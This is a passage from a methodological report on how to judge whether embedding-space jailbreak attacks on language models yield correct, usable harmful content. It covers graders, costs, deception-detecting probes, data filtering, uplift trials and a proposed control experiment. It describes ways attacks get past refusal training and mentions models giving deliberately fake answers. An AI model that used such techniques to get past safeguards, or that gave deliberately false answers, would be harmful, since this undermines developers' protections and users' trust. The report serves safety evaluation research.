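| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method without the reference | 18.5% |
| Human majority | 11.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method with the reference | 9.7% |

Removing the reference almost doubled the success rate, so the reference strongly affects the grader's verdicts. But the method and the human labellers could have approved different responses and still produced matching averages. The labellers were five graduate students, who may not have been able to spot technical errors. A mistake by GPT-3.5 in the reference could also lead the grader to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

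Liu and colleagues classed few failures as "incorrect" and many as "unhelpful", but Wu and colleagues traced most of their reclassified responses to factual or procedural errors. Part of the disagreement may arise because Liu and colleagues test for correctness last, so a response that is both vague and wrong is classed as unhelpful. The two studies also used different attacks and requests. It isn't clear from this evidence whether attacked answers fail mainly because they are wrong or because they say too little.

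### What expert grading would cost

The obvious remedy is to use graders who know the subject. Mu describes expert grading as costly and hard to scale to the thousands of responses in a typical study, but gives no price. Researchers use experts sparingly. Volunteers wrote BabyBLUE's scientific reference answers, and two experts labelled 700 of the 32,491 responses in the *GuidedBench* study. The two experts agreed on 93.4% of the 700, but they too were labelling whether the attack succeeded, not testing each claim.

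SEAV is cheap compared with expert grading. It needs about eight model calls and five searches per response, and Wu and colleagues estimate that it costs roughly $200 per 1,000 responses. An attack on 100 requests with 20 checks each produces 2,000 responses, which would cost about $400 to grade at that rate. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each response would need 500 hours.

Instead of grading every response, an expert could grade a random sample of 100 in 25 hours and estimate the share of correct answers to within about ten percentage points. Code is easier to grade because a program can run it and record the result. For most other hazardous subjects, even an expert can only judge whether the instructions should work.

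### What researchers have tried on embedding-attacked answers

Nobody appears to have used any of these correctness checks on the output of an embedding-space attack. Neither the HarmBench classifier in the original study nor the two language models in Li, Fung and colleagues' re-test checked accuracy. The published results for BabyBLUE, SEAV, and Liu and colleagues' method do not include soft-token attacks.

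The nearest case is *GuidedBench*'s test of a method by Xu and colleagues that changes vectors in a model's inner layers. The method scored 34.7% on Llama 2, the highest of the ten attacks on that model, and 17.6% on Llama 3.1. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 rated almost all of the Llama 2 responses useful. The requests and the scoring differ, so the gap doesn't measure the error in either result, but it suggests that responses that a general grader rates useful can leave out most of what a checklist requires.

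The results on fake answers may not apply directly to embedding-space attacks. The fake answers were meant to be convincing, whereas errors under these attacks are more likely to come from repetition, drift or missing knowledge. Some of these errors should be easier to spot, but a fluent answer with one wrong figure would be just as hard to catch as a deliberate fake.

Panfilov and colleagues were able to detect deliberate fakes with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. On three open-weight models, it flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. Anyone running an embedding-space attack already has the access that a probe needs. But soft tokens change the internal activity that the probe uses, so it would need to be tested again under attack. It may also miss unintentional errors, because it was designed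 to detect signs of deception.

The 100-token limit in *Soft Prompt Threats* is a more basic obstacle, because no grader can check steps the model never wrote. A fair test would let the attacked model finish its answers, and would include some harmless instructions with known errors to measure how many of those errors the grader misses.

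## What does a successful attack show about the harm a model can do?

A successful embedding-space attack shows that someone with a model's weights can get past its refusals. Showing that the model can help someone do harm takes separate evidence that the answers are correct, that they come from the model, and that a person could use them. A failed attack is also only weak evidence that the model can't help, because the attack itself may worsen the answers of a model that knows the material.

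### From a grader's verdict to real help

The argument from a reported success to a real danger has four steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What could break it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader reports a success, so the model complied | The grader mistakes garbled or off-topic text for compliance | Human labels on outputs from the same attack |
| The model complied, so its answer is correct | The answer is fluent but wrong, or stops too early | Questions with known answers, code that a program can run, or expert checks |
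| The answer is correct, so the model holds the knowledge | The attack supplied the answer, the prompt contained it, or the model guessed | Controls for injected content, including the same attack on a model that never learned the facts |
| The model holds the knowledge, so it gives a user real help | The user can't spot errors, lacks practical skill, or could have found the answer elsewhere | A trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't |

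To see how much the steps can take away, let $s$ be the share of requests that the grader marks as successes and $p$ the share of those in which the model really complied. Let $c$ be the share of compliant answers that are correct and complete, and $h$ the share of correct answers that let a user do something they otherwise couldn't. Then

$$\text{share of requests that lead to real help} = s \cdot p \cdot c \cdot h$$

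With hypothetical values of 95%, 80%, 50% and 20%, a 95% success rate would mean real help on 7.6% of requests. The formula leaves out any real successes that the grader missed. Researchers can get $s$ from a program and $p$ from human labels, but $h$ requires a trial with people.

This product leaves out whether the model holds the knowledge, because a correct answer is equally useful wherever it came from. But the source matters for predicting what other attackers could do. If the answer came from the model's weights, other methods can probably elicit it too, whereas if it came from the soft tokens, the attacker already had it.

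### Models that never learned the subject

The best way to test whether a successful attack shows that a model has the relevant knowledge is to attack models that lack it. If the attack raises their scores, something other than knowledge must explain the rise.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, some of them on data with documents about hazardous biology removed. In the strictest version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

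The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breakers in models trained on the hazardous material, which suggests that those models had kept the hazardous knowledge.

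Perturbing the filtered models' internal vectors raised only their multiple-choice scores. Based on those scores alone, the attack would have seemed to recover knowledge the models had probably never learned.

In another experiment, the team had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and trained models on the rewritten versions, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. But fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

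A filtered model can therefore serve as a baseline for an attack:

$$\text{gain due to knowledge} \approx S_{\text{unfiltered}} - S_{\text{filtered}}$$

where both scores are under the same attack. Suppose an attack brings the unfiltered model to 60% and the filtered one to 40% on a test where guessing scores 25%. Only 20 of the 35 points above chance would then be evidence of knowledge. The estimate is rough, because no filter catches everything and the two models may respond differently to the attack.

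A model can also give correct information that it didn't learn in training, if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. As the team notes, a model that depends on a search tool to supply such text probably adds little, since the user could search directly. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires combining dozens of papers.

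### When a poor answer understates capability

Circuit breakers can make a model appear to lack information it has. In the same experiment, models with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted answering even when given an abstract that contained the answer. An evaluator who saw only this result might have concluded that the models couldn't use the information. After fine-tuning, none of the models resisted when they were also given the abstract.

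A failed embedding-space attack can also mislead an evaluator. The model may lack the knowledge, but the optimisation may instead have stalled, or the soft tokens may have spoiled an answer the model could otherwise have given. Any single method of elicitation therefore gives only a lower bound, as Che and colleagues describe for prompt tests.

The remedy is to try several methods and take the best result. If $A_m$ is the accuracy that method $m$ brings out and $C$ is the accuracy the model is capable of, then

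$$C \;\ge\; \max_m A_m$$

as long as none of the methods teaches the model the answers and the best score isn't a fluke. Two comparisons matter most. One is fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, which leaves its input vectors alone. The other is a version of the model without refusal training, which developers often have and outsiders usually don't. Fine-tuning isn't a perfect reference, since training too hard for harmfulness can ruin a model's general accuracy.

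If embedding-space attacks follow the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found for text attacks, they should spoil fewer answers as models become more capable.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering doesn't always remove a capability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training was scaled up, and traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the release and kept the general coding tasks.

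Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software to test how removing the security material from training affected the model. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the software run code that the model chose. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%. According to Maier, the released version was still substantially stronger at these tasks than the previous model, Kimi K3.

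The model had three attempts at each task, so the scores don't directly measure how often a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, that rate would be between 43% and 81% for the released version and between 54% and 90.5% for the other version.

Several differences could explain why filtering worked so much better in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned. Kimi is also hundreds of times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference in tests may matter most. A biology question tests whether the model has learned a fact, while an exploit task supplies the code and tests general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

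The Kimi test has a big advantage over a grader's label for judging harm because it scores whether an exploit works. The score therefore covers both correctness and usability, and a convincing but broken exploit would get no credit.

### Whether correct answers help people

A model's high scores on expert questions don't guarantee that a beginner can use its answers. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear what that meant for novices in a laboratory.

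*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks based on the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

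So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The group with the models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that people with the models succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The low completion rates were partly due to wrong advice from the models, not only to a lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded (21%). According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate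 at the hands-on stage to as much as 41%. The other participants might still have failed with better advice. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the advice, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

The models in this trial weren't under attack. If an embedding-space attack adds errors, they would probably hinder novices most, because novices are the least able to notice them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can discard bad suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, so a specialist could get value from attacked output that is useless to a beginner.

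### Non-refusal or usable content

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer to a harmful request should count as a successful attack. Those who count it argue that the safeguard failed, because the developer trained the model to refuse and it didn't. Wu and colleagues accept this argument, although their own method counts only workable answers. The next version of the model might give the right answer if its safeguard has the same flaw. Some requests also have no correct answer, such as a request for a threatening email, which does harm as soon as someone sends it.

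Counting only usable content measures the danger a model poses. Suppose model A answers all of 100 harmful requests but gets 5% of them right, while model B answers only 20 and gets 90% of those right. Model A refuses far less often, but it gives 5 usable answers and model B gives 18. Ranking the models by compliance would therefore wrongly rate model A as more dangerous.

Usable content matters most when the request is for a procedure. Wu and colleagues classified 95% of 322 benchmark requests as asking for one, but they had chosen those requests because the responses contained ordered steps. Responses with ordered steps made up about 40% of a wider sample of 807.

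Evaluators can report both whether a model's safeguards work and how much harm it could do. CAISI, a US government testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute reported both for Kimi K3, and they could not have inferred either result from the other. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

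A developer can therefore learn a lot from the compliance rate alone about whether refusal training will protect an open-weight model. If embedding-space attacks reliably get past the refusals, the training won't stop a capable attacker. The decision to release the weights then depends on what the model can do without refusals, which the compliance rate doesn't measure.

### An experiment with harmless questions

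The experiment that would settle most of this needs no hazardous content. Researchers would train a model to refuse harmless questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and measure how many correct answers an embedding-space attack gets back. They would compare several versions:

| Version of the model | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Original, before refusal training | What the model can do |
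| Refusing, no attack | How well the refusals hold |
| Refusing, attacked at a range of perturbation sizes | How many correct answers the attack brings out at each size |
| Refusing, then fine-tuned to answer | Whether another method brings out more |
| Original, with the same soft tokens or random ones of equal size | How much damage the vectors do when there is no refusal to overcome |
| A model that never learned the facts, attacked | How much of the score comes from guessing or injected content |

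The main result would be the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovers. If $A(r)$ is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly under a perturbation of size $r$, with refusals counted as wrong, then

$$R(r) = \frac{A(r) - A_{\text{refusing}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{refusing}}}$$

Suppose the original model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the refusing model answers none. At a moderate perturbation size, the attacked model answers 95% of the questions and gets 80% of those right, so $A$ is 76% and $R$ is 84%. At a larger size, it answers every question but gets 45% right, so $R$ falls to 50% even though the usual success rate rises from 95% to 100%.

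If the attack and fine-tuning both recover nearly all the ability the model had before refusal training, answers given under attack fairly reflect what the model can do. If only fine-tuning does, poor answers under attack understate the model's ability. If neither does, refusal training may have damaged the model's knowledge, or both methods may be too weak to recover it.

The experiment should vary perturbation size and the number of optimisation steps separately, since past experiments have usually changed them together. The attack should target an opening that agrees to answer but contains none of the answer. Researchers should choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another. The questions should include short facts, multi-step mathematics and programming tasks, and researchers should let the model finish its answers. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the margin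 of error on each score would be about three percentage points. The closest existing design is Che and colleagues' comparison of embedding-space attacks, fine-tuning and the original model, but it used multiple-choice questions.

Refusals that researchers train into a model for an experiment may be easier to overcome than those produced by a developer's full safety training. Researchers should therefore also repeat the test on a model with its normal safeguards, using harmless questions that it already refuses.

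### What a report of an attack should state

Researchers could supply much of the following from outputs they already have:

- the exact model, and how often it complies with the same requests without an attack
- whether the attack is individual or universal, what the target contains, and whether the test requests played any part in the fitting
- the size of the perturbation and the number of optimisation steps behind the responses that were graded
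- the number of attempts per request, with the success rate for a single response as well as the cumulative rate
- the length limit on responses, and how many responses hit it
- the grader and its version, with its precision and recall on a human-labelled sample from the same attack
- separate results for non-refusal, coherence, relevance, correctness and usability, with any untested level marked as untested
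- accuracy on questions with known answers under the same attack, beside the unattacked model and a fine-tuned one
- the controls used for injected content
- a random sample of complete responses to harmless requests, so that readers can judge the writing for themselves
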